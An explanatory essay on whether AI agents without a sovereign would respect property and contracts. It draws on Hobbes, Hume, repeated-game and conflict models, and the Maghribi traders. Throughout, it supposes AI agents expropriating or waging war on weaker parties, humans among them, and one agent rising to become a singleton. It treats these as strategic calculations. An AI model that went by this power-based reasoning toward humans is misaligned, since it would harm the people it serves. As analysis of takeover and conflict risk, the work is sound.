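# Self-enforcing property and contract among AI agents without a sovereign

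## What a property regime without a sovereign is

A property regime is a set of rules about who controls what and how control passes from one holder to another. In most familiar regimes, a state enforces the rules through courts that hear disputes and officers who carry out the judgments. A sovereign is an authority strong enough to impose its rulings on every other agent, and philosophers and economists have long asked whether ownership and agreements can survive without one.

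Suppose that several AI systems, each with its own goals, control factories, data centres and power stations. They trade, but any of them could also attack another, physically or by breaking into its computers, and no court can compel them. When would an agent that could seize a neighbour's power station leave it alone? And if an agent has promised energy next month in return for computing time today, why would it deliver?

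An agent might have no wish to steal. Hume, in "Of Justice", from his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), observed that property would be pointless among people who had everything in abundance, or who cared for each other as much as for themselves. He also thought that desperate want suspends property, as when the survivors of a shipwreck grab whatever will keep them afloat. The hard case is in between, where goods are scarce but not desperately so and each agent mostly looks after itself.

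An agent's holdings are the things that it controls and that others treat as its own, such as land, goods, computing hardware, energy and money. Expropriation means taking another agent's holdings without consent or payment. A rule is self-enforcing when it is in each agent's own interest to keep it, given that the others keep it. Such a rule need not protect an agent who keeps it when the others do not. Hume imagined a virtuous man stranded among ruffians, who has no choice but to arm himself with whatever sword he can seize, no matter whose it is.

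States face the same problem. Friedman, in *A Positive Account of Rights*, asks why people behave differently once a law has passed, since uniforms and robes cannot by themselves compel anyone. Police and judges need reasons of their own to do their jobs. Crawford (2022), in *Property as Emergent Order*, argues that many of the basic norms for dealing with scarcity developed without courts or legislatures, though he also sets limits to that explanation. So self-enforcing property is a familiar idea. The AI case is unusual in how large the capability gap could be, meaning the difference between agents in the power to fight, produce, bargain or coordinate. An agent can be strong in one of these and weak in another. For example, it might produce ten times as much as its neighbours and still be easy to sabotage.

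Asking whether AI agents would respect property is therefore too coarse. Agents of roughly equal strength might respect one another's holdings, but whether strong agents would respect the holdings of weak ones, including humans, is a separate question. An arrangement that works today also may not last, because agents grow at different rates and the balance of power that supported a rule can disappear.

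An agent that pulls far enough ahead of the others becomes the sovereign. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one. An agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He thought it could end arms races, but also that if it went bad, a whole civilization would go bad. The alternative is a polycentric order, which has many overlapping centres of decision and none above the rest. The boundary between the two is blurry because, on Bostrom's broad definition, a single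 self-enforcing moral code that everyone adopted would be a singleton if it prescribed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour.

### When honesty pays

Game theorists study the temptation to cheat with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual honesty to mutual cheating. Suppose two AI agents trade energy for computing time every month, and each can either deliver or cheat. *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses payoffs of 3 each (R) if both players are honest, 1 each (P) if both cheat, and 5 (T) for a lone cheat, whose victim gets 0. If the agents trade only once, both cheat.

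Repetition can change that. Under a strategy called grim trigger, each agent is honest for as long as everyone has been honest, and after any cheating both cheat forever. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a gain next period relative to the same gain now. Write it δ. Permanent honesty is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth T at once and P in every later period, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

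R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from cheating, and the bottom is that gain plus R − P, the cheat's loss in each later period. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that discount factor, honesty and cheating are both worth 6. An agent with δ = 0.8 delivers because honesty is worth 15 to it and cheating 9. An agent with δ = 0.4 cheats because honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses payoffs of 50, 30 and 20, for which the threshold is 2/3.

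The condition depends on several assumptions. Each agent must notice cheating promptly. The agents must also not know which round is the last. As the course handout *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* shows, if they do know, both cheat in the final round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. A known end does not always prevent cooperation, however. Myerson adds a final round in which both friendliness and hostility are stable, and the prospect of a hostile ending keeps the earlier rounds honest. Finally, each agent needs some idea of how patient the other is. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, find that when players lack this knowledge, full cooperation under grim-trigger strategies requires further conditions.

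Shifting power also changes an agent's effective discount factor, δ. Suppose an agent values a payoff next month at 0.95 of the same payoff now, but thinks there is only a 50% chance each month that its partner will still be around to trade or retaliate. Its effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, just below the threshold, so it cheats even though this month's bargain hasn't changed.

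Unequal strength changes the payoffs. P is what an agent gets once cooperation has collapsed, and a strong agent may still do quite well then. With T at 5 and R at 3, raising the strong agent's P from 1 to 2 raises its threshold from 0.5 to about 0.67, and a P of 2.8 raises it to about 0.91. Once P reaches 3, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, because the strong agent does at least as well after a collapse as it does by cooperating. The strong agent's patience then no longer protects the weaker party.

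### Why agents must also expect the same rule

Meeting the condition makes honesty possible but not certain. Mutual cheating forever is also self-enforcing, since nobody gains by being the only honest party. Game theorists call a pattern in which each player does best given what the others do a Nash equilibrium. Folk theorems show that repeated games among patient players generally have a great many of these equilibria. Kaushik Basu, in *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021), points out how easily players with mismatched expectations land on a disastrous outcome.

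Ownership has this structure even in a single encounter. In Myerson's game of rival claimants, two players stand near an asset worth 99, and each either claims it or defers. A lone claimant gets 99. If both claim, they fight, each loses 1, and neither gets the asset. In one equilibrium, the first player claims and the second defers, which is what it means for the first to own the asset. In another, the roles are reversed. In a third, neither player knows who the owner is, and each claims with probability 0.99. Each player's expected payoff is then zero, because they share no rule about who owns the asset and so fight over it about 98 times in 100.

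In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how agents settle on a rule through focal points, which are options that they expect one another to choose because they stand out. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, illustrates the idea with strangers in a circle who each write down one person's name and win money only if all the names match. Someone walks in and puts a crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't change the payoffs, but it gives everyone a reason to write that player's name. In a society whose leaders carry a staff instead of wearing a crown, a staff would have the same effect.

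The same essay discusses Basu's puzzle of why a visitor should pay a taxi driver after getting out, with no police in sight, when a pedestrian whom the driver threatened in the same way would refuse. Both confrontations offer the same choices and payoffs. The ride is over, so it can affect the outcome only by shaping both people's expectations about whose claim will prevail. Myerson calculates that if they disputed $20 without a shared rule, and each minute of quarrelling cost each of them $1, they would argue for almost ten minutes on average and use up the whole expected gain.

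AI agents would need some equivalent, such as first possession, a public register or the ruling of an arbitrator they all recognise. Such a rule can be quite arbitrary and still work, but it cannot hold agents to a pattern that is not an equilibrium. In a variant of the crown game, players earn money each time somebody writes their own name, so everyone writes their own name, however conspicuous the crown is.

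That limit matters most for weak owners. Suppose we change the claimants' game so that the winner of a fight takes the asset, worth 99, and fighting costs each side 60. If the sides are equally strong, each can expect to lose 10.5 by fighting (half of 99, minus 60), so either will defer to a recognised owner. If one side wins nine fights in ten, it can expect to gain 29.1 (89.1 minus 60), and it will claim the asset even if the other side is the owner by custom. In a single encounter, no focal point can make the stronger side defer. Only something outside the encounter could, such as lost trade, retaliation by third parties or the stronger side's own scruples.

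### Hobbes and Hume on strength

Two classic accounts of property disagree about how much inequality to expect. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), begins from shared vulnerability. People differ in strength and wit, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two who want the same thing become enemies. Whoever plants or builds can expect others to come and dispossess him, and the invader is then in the same danger from the next. This mutual distrust, which Hobbes called "diffidence", gives even a contented owner a reason to strike first.

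Myerson's game about friendly and hostile relationships quantifies that fear. Each player gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, the aggressor gets 40 and the victim gets nothing. Neither player gains by attacking a friendly one, but being friendly is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to be friendly. Two agents that both want peace can therefore fight because neither is sure enough that the other will be friendly.

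The same vulnerability makes peace rational. Under Hobbes's second law of nature, each man should lay down his right to everything when others are willing to do the same. But Hobbes denied that such terms are secure without a power to enforce them. In his state of nature there is "no mine and thine distinct", and each man has what he can get for as long as he can keep it. He allowed that independent kings, though they keep their weapons pointed at one another, avoid the misery of lone individuals because they protect their subjects' industry. An AI agent with its own factories and defences may be more like one of those kings than like a lone individual.

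In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers the Fool, who asks why a man should keep an agreement when breaking it would make him strong enough to ignore everyone else's power. In the terms used above, the Fool describes a case with a very large T and a high P. Hobbes replies that no one can survive the state of war without confederates, and that a man known to break faith can stay in a confederacy only through the others' mistake, which he cannot count on. This is a good argument against anyone who needs allies, but it does not apply to an agent that can defend itself alone. Hobbes also limits it to cases where the other side has already performed or some power can compel performance.

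The chapter also argues that even if nature made men unequal, the strong must grant equal terms, because those who think themselves equal will not make peace on any others. This argument works only if the weaker party's refusal would leave the stronger worse off. Hobbes accepted this in *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, where he wrote that if there had been a man of "Power Irresistible", that man would have had no reason not to rule the rest at his own discretion. Hobbes had God in mind and thought no man had such power.

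Hume imagined creatures living among us who are rational but so inferior in body and mind that they could never resist, or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". The laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not, and they could hold no property against us: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Annette Baier's commentary *Hume on Resentment* shows how little their rationality would help them. They could obey, give up what they have and resent their position, but they would be neither parties to nor beneficiaries of the conventions of justice.

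The condition is strict, since Hume's creatures are incapable of *all* resistance, and his own examples show that human groups seldom meet it. Hume thought animals meet it. Europeans' superiority over the peoples he called "barbarous Indians" only "tempted us to imagine" that those peoples did too, and the Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Believing that the other side is helpless can be enough for people to feel entitled to seize its property, whether or not the belief is true. Hume also thought that men acting together have the bodily force to keep women without property, but that women commonly "break the confederacy" through social skill and charm. His explanation is dated, but his point about confederacies holds up better. A group with less force may have other kinds of influence, and the strong can dominate it only while they stay united.

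Hobbes and Hume agree, then, that an agent that nobody can hurt has no self-interested reason to respect anyone's holdings. The economist James Buchanan, in *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, complained that theorists had often assumed basic equality without saying so, and he set out to explain property rights among self-interested people without that assumption. Neither Hobbes nor Hume says how large a gap in power must be before the stronger agent has no such reason in practice. Working that out takes a model in which agents choose how much effort to spend on fighting. The dispute over whether AI agents would spare human property depends largely on whether the gap between them and humans would be that large.

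## A model of armed agents with no law

Economists have modelled a world in which no law stops anyone from stealing and each agent decides how much of its wealth to spend on weapons. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above, and argues that such a system can have an order of its own. Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2009), in a book chapter of the same title, give as examples gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold-rush miners facing claim jumpers, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Fish in the open sea are not an example, because they eat what they find and defend no territory.

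### Choosing between arms and output

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out the basic version with two agents. Each has R units of resources, which for an AI agent might be computing hardware and energy. It spends G of them on arms and turns the rest into goods. All the goods go into one pool, and the agents' arms decide who gets how much of it. Agent 1's share is

p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m),

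and agent 2 gets the remainder, p2. We can read p1 either as the chance of winning the whole pool in a war or as a share of the pool under a settlement. An agent that is indifferent to risk values the two equally.

The exponent m is decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in fighting effort increases an agent's share of what is fought over. An agent with twice its rival's arms gets 59% of the pool if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 89% if m is 3. Skaperdas (2005) suggests in *Anarchy* that the big armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

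To see how much an agent spends on arms, write Y for the total output, 2R − G1 − G2. Agent 1 receives p1 × Y. If it moves one more unit from production to arms, the pool shrinks by one unit, and agent 1 bears p1 of that loss. In return its share of the pool grows by m × p1 × p2/G1, which is the slope of the formula for p1. It stops buying arms when the gain equals the loss:

m × p1 × p2 × Y/G1 = p1, or G1 = m × p2 × Y.

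Equal agents each get half the pool, so G = m × ½ × (2R − 2G). Solving for G gives

G = mR/(1 + m),

and each agent ends up with R/(1 + m).

At m = 1, half of all resources go to arms. If R is 100, each agent puts 50 into weapons and ends up with 50, instead of the 100 it would have with secure property. At m = 0.5, each puts a third into weapons and ends up with 67. Both agents would gain if both disarmed, but neither does, because if only one disarmed, the other could take the entire pool with the smallest possible arsenal.

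Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that agents can lose the goods they produce but not the resources they use to produce them. An AI agent that could capture a rival's data centre and go on using it would be fighting for much more. There is also no good basis for choosing a value of m, since Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates when they wrote. The model can show how its variables depend on each other, but its numbers are not forecasts.

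### When anarchy lasts

Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy is sustainable only if fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns (a low m) and each contestant's income exceeds the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise anarchy gives way to a scramble in which nobody holds anything or to a more organised system such as a hierarchy.

The two conditions are connected, because a higher m means more spending on arms and less income. Suppose each agent in the example above needs 60 units to keep its machines running. At m = 0.5 it has 67 units and survives, but at m = 1 it has 50 and does not. Hirshleifer (1989) shows in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that when decisiveness m is above 1, small forces have increasing returns, so an agent gains little from its first units of arms and more from later ones. An agent that falls behind may therefore have little reason to fight at all.

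Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, reached the opposite result by changing one assumption. It replaced Hirshleifer's single actors with groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to the others, a collective action problem. In this model, the mix of fighting and production stays stable even when m is above 1 and agents need high incomes. It becomes easier to disrupt as decisiveness rises or as the groups' fighting efficiencies diverge, and higher decisiveness also reduces the number of groups that can coexist.

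Which result fits AI agents better depends on what counts as a single agent. Thousands of copies of one system that share a goal and don't shirk would be close to Hirshleifer's single actor. A company run by many AI systems with separate interests would be more like one of Hausken's groups, and its internal conflict might make its neighbours safer.

An anarchy that is stable from year to year may not last, because winners can use their gains to fight better. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, argues that "success feeds on success", so one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low. In Bostrom's terms, high decisiveness pushes a polycentric order towards a singleton.

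### Why productive agents can be weak

Skaperdas finds that the more productive agent can end up with less. Suppose that two agents each have 100 units of resources and m is 1, but agent 1 makes four goods from each unit and agent 2 makes only one. Agent 1 gives up four goods for each unit it puts into arms and agent 2 gives up only one, so agent 1 arms less. It puts about 42 units into arms and agent 2 puts in about 83. Agent 1 makes 233 of the 250 goods in the pool and gets 83 of them, while agent 2 gets 167. With secure property they would have had 400 and 100. In general, if agent 1 is b times as productive as agent 2, the ratio of its share to agent 2's is 1 to b^(m/(1 + m)).

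Skaperdas connects this with the repeated conquest of rich, settled states by poorer peoples from Central Asia. He also describes work by Francisco Gonzalez, who found conditions under which an agent would refuse a better technology, even a free one, because adopting it would weaken the agent against rivals.

Wealth gives little protection in this model too. If the agents are equally productive but one has 150 units of resources and the other 100, both spend 62.5 on arms at m = 1 and both end up with 62.5. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer agent has less to lose by taking resources out of production, so it puts a larger fraction of what it has into fighting.

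Skaperdas warns against taking either result literally. In a more general model of production, the less productive agent isn't necessarily the more powerful one, although higher productivity still tends to reduce an agent's power. If agents dislike risk, or produce goods that are worth more in combination, the richer agent usually has more power. The paradox of power also fails when the gap in wealth is large. At m = 1, an agent with less than a third of its rival's resources can't match the rival's arms even by putting all its resources into arms.

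### A gap in fighting ability

An AI agent might instead be better at fighting, for example because it finds flaws in other agents' software faster than they can repair them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a formula for contests in which one side has such an advantage. The calculation below extends their work by putting that formula into their model of arms and output. They do not report this result, and the numbers are only illustrative.

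Keep resources and productivity equal, and multiply agent 1's fighting term by a number a greater than 1:

p1 = aG1^m / (aG1^m + G2^m).

The slope of p1 has the same form as before, so G1 = m × p2 × Y and G2 = m × p1 × Y. The weaker agent therefore arms more heavily, in the ratio G2/G1 = p1/p2. The contest formula also requires that p1/p2 = a(G1/G2)^m. Substituting one into the other gives (p1/p2)^(1 + m) = a, or

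p1/p2 = a^(1/(1 + m)).

Adding the two spending equations gives total output, which is 2R/(1 + m) whatever the value of a. For m up to 1, the weak agent never needs to spend more than it has, so the solution holds for any gap, however large. With R = 100, secure property would give each agent 100. Without it they get the following:

| Fighting advantage a | Decisiveness m | Weak agent's arms | Weak agent's income | Strong agent's income |
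|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 91 | 9 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 64 | 6 | 127 |

At m = 1 the strong agent always does worse than under secure property. When a is 100, each agent ends up with exactly what it produced, 91 for the strong agent and 9 for the weak one. The weak agent is poor because it has to spend nearly everything on defence. The strong agent would gain 9 from secure property when a is 100, but only 1 when a is 10,000. It has a self-interested reason to respect property however large the gap, but a small burden from keeping the rules would outweigh that reason.

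When m is below 1, a strong enough agent prefers anarchy outright. Its income is p1 × 2R/(1 + m), which exceeds R when p1 is greater than (1 + m)/2. In terms of a, that means

a > ((1 + m)/(1 − m))^(1 + m),

which is about 5.2 at m = 0.5 and about 52 at m = 0.8. The low decisiveness that helps Hirshleifer's anarchy to survive therefore also makes it attractive to the strong. When arms bring a smaller return, the weak agent buys fewer of them and produces more that the strong one can take. In the table's last row it produces 36 and keeps 6.

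The size of the threshold depends on what a measures. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper mentions a coefficient for the effectiveness of each side's effort, which would be raised to the power m along with the effort. If agent 1's weapons are e times as effective, unit for unit, then a = e^m. The threshold of 5.2 at m = 0.5 then means weapons 27 times as effective. With weapons 100 times as effective and m at 0.5, the strong agent gets about 110 and the weak one about 24. The strong agent still prefers anarchy, but the weak one keeps considerably more.

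The formula also exaggerates how helpless an unarmed agent is. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that when success depends on the ratio of the two sides' arms, an agent with none loses everything to a rival with almost none. Neither unarmed peace nor surrender can then be an equilibrium. He proposed that success might depend instead on the difference between the two sides' arms. In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first puts about 66 into fighting, and the second puts in nothing but still keeps about 7% of the prize. When the stakes are smaller and equal, neither side fights and they split the prize evenly. Hirshleifer thought that the ratio formula fitted an open battlefield with full information, and that the difference formula fitted places with refuges, poor information and victors who tire or get distracted. An AI agent that could hide copies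 of itself and its data might be in the second situation. It could then submit and keep a small part of what it had, instead of devoting 91% of its resources to defence.

Hiding production would also help. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider agents that can switch to an inferior good that nobody can steal. Equal agents at m = 1 abandon the shared pool if the safe good yields more than half as much. The weak agent in the example with a = 100 and m = 1 keeps only about 9% of each extra unit it adds to the pool, so it would do better to produce even a safe good worth 10% as much. A strong agent that lives partly by plunder could lose that income if its victims switched to the safe good.

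A model with only two agents leaves out the defence Hobbes relied on, in which the weak combine against the strong. Skaperdas reports that economists' models of alliances make no general prediction. Some lead to a single alliance of everyone, while others allow several different groupings.

### Why agents fight when they could settle

War usually destroys things, so both sides should prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas' model, if equal agents have R = 100 and m = 1, and war would destroy 20% of the goods, each can expect 40 from war. If they instead expect to settle and split the savings from avoiding war equally, each spends 44 on arms and ends up with 56. Agents that dislike risk have even more reason to settle.

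Agents that settle still keep their arms, because the arms enforce the deal. In one of Skaperdas's examples, expecting a settlement even raises spending on arms, because each side wants a better bargaining position and there is more to divide when nothing is destroyed. Agents arm less when the rule for dividing the goods gives less weight to what each side could get by fighting, so a norm against threats can make everyone richer without any authority to enforce it.

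A settlement also need not respect the weaker side's property. With a = 100 and m = 1, the two agents have 100 between them in anarchy and would have 200 if neither armed. If they agreed that the weak agent would hand over 41, it would have 59 and the strong agent 141, each 50 more than in anarchy. The strong agent would prefer that tribute to a rule under which both keep what they make. If the weak agent disarmed as part of the deal, it could not stop the strong one from demanding more.

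Agents can fail to reach a deal because they don't know each other's strength and each has a reason to exaggerate its own. Agents that could inspect one another perfectly would avoid that problem, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that even fully informed agents can choose war if they cannot make binding long-term agreements about arms. They credit James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) with developing the same line of explanation.

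Skaperdas has a simple example with two periods. In each there are 100 units to share, and each side has to spend 20 on arms. Settling gives each side 50 − 20 = 30 per period. A war in the first period destroys 20 units and gives each side an even chance at the other 80, so its expected payoff is 40 − 20 = 20. But it also eliminates the loser. In the second period the winner has all 100 units and needs no arms, which is worth 50 to a side that has an even chance of being the winner. With discount factor δ, war is better than settling when

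20 + 50δ > 30 + 30δ,

which is true whenever δ is above 0.5. At 0.9, war is worth 65 and peace 57.

Patience makes war worthwhile in this model, although it made honesty worthwhile in repeated trade, because victory removes the rival and the need to keep arming against it. If both sides could disarm permanently and trust each other to stay disarmed, each would get 50 per period from peace, and war would not be worthwhile at any discount factor.

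The attraction of a decisive war depends on how much it would destroy. In a version of the model where the destruction also reduces second-period resources, Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that equal agents prefer war when the fraction that survives is greater than

(1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δm/2).

For fully patient agents with m = 1, that fraction is 0.8, so they fight if war would destroy less than 20%. At m = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 11%. A war between AI agents fought mainly by taking over computers might leave most of the hardware intact, which would make it more tempting than a war that destroyed factories.

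Promises are harder still to believe when one side is growing faster than the other. Suppose A and B divide one unit of income every period, forever, and war would permanently destroy 20% of it and give the rest to the winner. B has an even chance of winning this period, but A is growing, and from next period on B's chance will be only 0.1. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the full income stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the income left after a war is worth 8. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 8 = 4.0.

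A cannot offer B a peace worth that much. A can give B at most the whole unit this period. From next period, B could expect only 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 from fighting, so A would not need to offer it more than that. Discounted to this period, 0.8 is worth 0.72. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.72 = 1.72 to B, so B attacks. B would attack even if A later gave up as much as it could without preferring war itself, because peace would then be worth only 3.52 to B.

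Each agent can expect only 4.0 from war now, so both would be better off with a permanent split of 55 to 45, worth 5.5 to A and 4.5 to B. A would gladly promise this split. But once A has grown, it can expect 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from fighting, so it will no longer want to keep the promise, and B knows this in advance. Treaties between the United States and Native nations faced a similar shift in power.

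Peace depends on how quickly power shifts. If A will later concede only the minimum, B accepts peace when it expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0.42, because A can compensate it out of this period's income. If B expects its chance to fall to 0.41, even all of that income is not enough. An AI agent that improves quickly could therefore provoke an attack without threatening anyone. Its assurances would be more believable if it grew more slowly, or if its neighbours could still punish it for breaking its word after it had grown.

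## Medieval traders who policed one another by reputation

When there are just two agents, only the victim can punish a cheat. In a larger group, agents whom the cheat did not harm can punish it too, which is called collective punishment. The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century.

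A merchant in Fustat (old Cairo) with pepper to sell in Sicily could sail there himself or send the pepper to an agent in Palermo. If he used an agent, he could not see what price the agent got. The agent could run off with the goods, report a lower price or not try very hard. Avner Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the Maghribi traders solved this problem by forming a coalition. Members worked as agents for one another, and no member would hire an agent who had cheated any other member.

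The evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a Fustat synagogue, where people left documents that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 of the traders' documents, most of them letters. According to Greif's *The Maghribi traders* (2012), about 15% of the content of the merchants' letters is about how other traders behaved.

### Why shunning a cheat pays

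Collective punishment lowers the wage a merchant must pay to keep an agent honest. This example simplifies Greif's model and uses invented numbers. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 100, has a discount factor of 0.9 and earns nothing when out of work. An honest agent who loses his post finds another at once. If he earns a wage W every period, the present value of staying honest is W/(1 − 0.9), or 10W.

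If no member would ever hire a thief again, stealing is worth 100 and nothing afterwards, so a wage of 10 is enough to keep the agent honest. If a thief could find a new employer in the very next period, stealing would cost him only one period's wage, and the merchant would have to pay him 100. More generally, if a thief has a chance h of finding a new post in each period, and the goods are worth A, the lowest wage that keeps him honest is

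W = A(1 − δ + δh).

With h at 0.5, the wage is 55.

Greif argues that even a merchant whom the thief never harmed will refuse to hire him, because a shunned agent has less to lose. Suppose that in each period there is a 10% chance that an agent's job ends for outside reasons, such as the merchant's bankruptcy. An honest agent then finds another job, but a known thief does not. The thief's job is therefore worth only W/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and he will steal again unless he earns at least 19. The merchant can hire an honest agent for 10, so he shuns the thief to save money, and nobody has to punish merchants who break the boycott. The boycott also doesn't depend on theft revealing a bad character, because all the agents in the model are equally willing to steal.

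The boycott depends on merchants expecting one another to take part. If they expect others to go on hiring known thieves, a known thief costs no more to hire than anyone else, and they have no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks culture helped determine which expectation prevailed, much as a focal point does. In his account, the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa expected only the victim and those close to him to respond to a theft, and they relied more on courts.

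Replacing an agent must also be cheap. If finding a new one cost more than the thief's extra wages, his employer would keep him on at the higher wage of 19, so stealing would increase his pay.

Outsiders do badly under this system. An agent who does not expect other members to hire him has less reason to protect his reputation among them, so he must be paid more to stay honest. In Greif's sample of the Maghribis' agents, only 2% were Muslims, although people of different faiths did plenty of other business together. By contrast, merchants in Genoa between 1155 and 1164 entrusted at least 18% of the value they sent abroad through agents to non-Genoese. The Maghribis thought trade with Christian Europe was very profitable, yet they rarely used agents there. A group of AI agents could exclude humans in the same way, without hostility towards them, if humans had less to lose from a bad reputation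 within the group.

### What the letters can prove

Several letters describe what happened to traders under suspicion. Abun ben Sadaqa, in Jerusalem, heard that people were accusing him of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He wrote to a former business associate that the associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and he complained elsewhere that nobody would be his partner. After Yahya ben Musa, in Tunisia, was accused from Fustat of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed him money refused to pay. Traders could punish a suspect this way because most Maghribi traders were both merchants and agents, so others usually held his goods or owed him money.

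An innocent trader could suffer too. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* describes a Tunisian trader who owed money to two creditors in Fustat and asked an associate there to pay them. The associate didn't, and the creditors sent letters all over the Mediterranean condemning the trader.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They find that the Maghribi traders used the legal system to enforce agency agreements. Some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, but it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that the Maghribis combined courts and reputation much as European merchants did.

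Greif replied that he had always accepted that the traders used courts, but argued that they seldom used them against agents. In a collection of 745 documents, he counted at most six court papers that could concern trade disputes. By his account, Edwards and Ogilvie attributed the shortage to Muslim courts' use of Arabic script, which gave people less reason to put court records in the Geniza, a store for sacred Hebrew writing. Greif answered that the Geniza contains many legal papers, including some in Arabic script, and that Jews still took most civil cases to Jewish courts.

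The number of lawsuits doesn't show how much the traders relied on courts because, as Greif concedes, a court that deters cheating well may also hear few cases. His better evidence is the kind of agreement the traders chose. About three-quarters of their agency relations were "formal friendships", in which traders did business for each other without pay. The law protected merchants less under this arrangement than under any other, so they must have been relying mainly on something other than the law. It could have been the whole group's opinion, or just the wish to keep a useful friend. The letters about Abun and Yahya support the first explanation, but a few cases cannot show how reliably the group punished cheats.

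The Maghribis lived under sovereign rulers, and their boycotts gave them no protection from those rulers. When officials in Fustat suspected one trader of helping a debtor escape, they confiscated the goods he had brought and tortured two of his relatives, who died.

### A judge without police

Gossip can work in a group whose members know one another, but large fairs brought strangers together. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how merchants might still punish cheats. The model was inspired by the law merchant, a body of medieval commercial law, and by the Champagne fairs in France, the centre of European trade around 1200.

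In their model, each meeting is a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, honesty can last even among traders who never meet twice, because a cheat's next partner punishes him. If nobody knows anything about a new partner's past, everyone cheats. A judge with no power to arrest anyone or seize anything can fill this gap by selling information. Each round has six stages:

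1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether his partner has refused to pay an earlier judgment.
2. The two traders do business, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A victim can appeal to the judge at his own expense, but only if he paid the fee in the first stage.
4. The judge discovers the truth and awards damages to an honest trader whose partner cheated.
5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
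6. The judge permanently records any refusal.

Traders then refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or who didn't pay the fee.

One of Milgrom and colleagues' examples shows why everyone follows this system. An honest trade is worth 1 to each side, and cheating an honest partner is worth 7 to the cheat. The fee is one-third and an appeal costs 3. Half of what a cheat pays is lost in the transfer, so he must pay 6 for his victim to receive damages of 3.

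To see why a cheat pays, start from the later stages. If he refuses, he loses all future trade, which would bring him two-thirds per period after the fee. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6, just enough to make him pay. The victim recovers 3, which just covers the cost of appealing. Cheating therefore brings 7 − 6 = 1, no more than honesty. And a trader pays the fee because otherwise his partner will cheat him and he will have no right to appeal. The general condition is

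(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)],

where Q is the fee, C is the cost of an appeal, α is the payoff from cheating and f(x) is what it costs a cheat to hand over x. J is the award of damages. It must be large enough to deter cheating and make an appeal worthwhile, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than leave. With a discount factor of 0.85, future trade would be worth only 3.8, and the cheat would leave.

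The fee solves a free-rider problem. Every trader benefits when others check for cheats, but each would rather not pay to check. Under this system, a trader can appeal only if he has first paid to check his partner. If the system works, nobody cheats, so the fee is the only cost anyone pays.

Cheats must also be able to pay damages without losing too much in the transfer. Milgrom and colleagues warn that the system may fail if most of the traders' wealth is in land or fixed capital. AI agents that owned mainly power stations could have this problem, though they might be able to pay in electricity.

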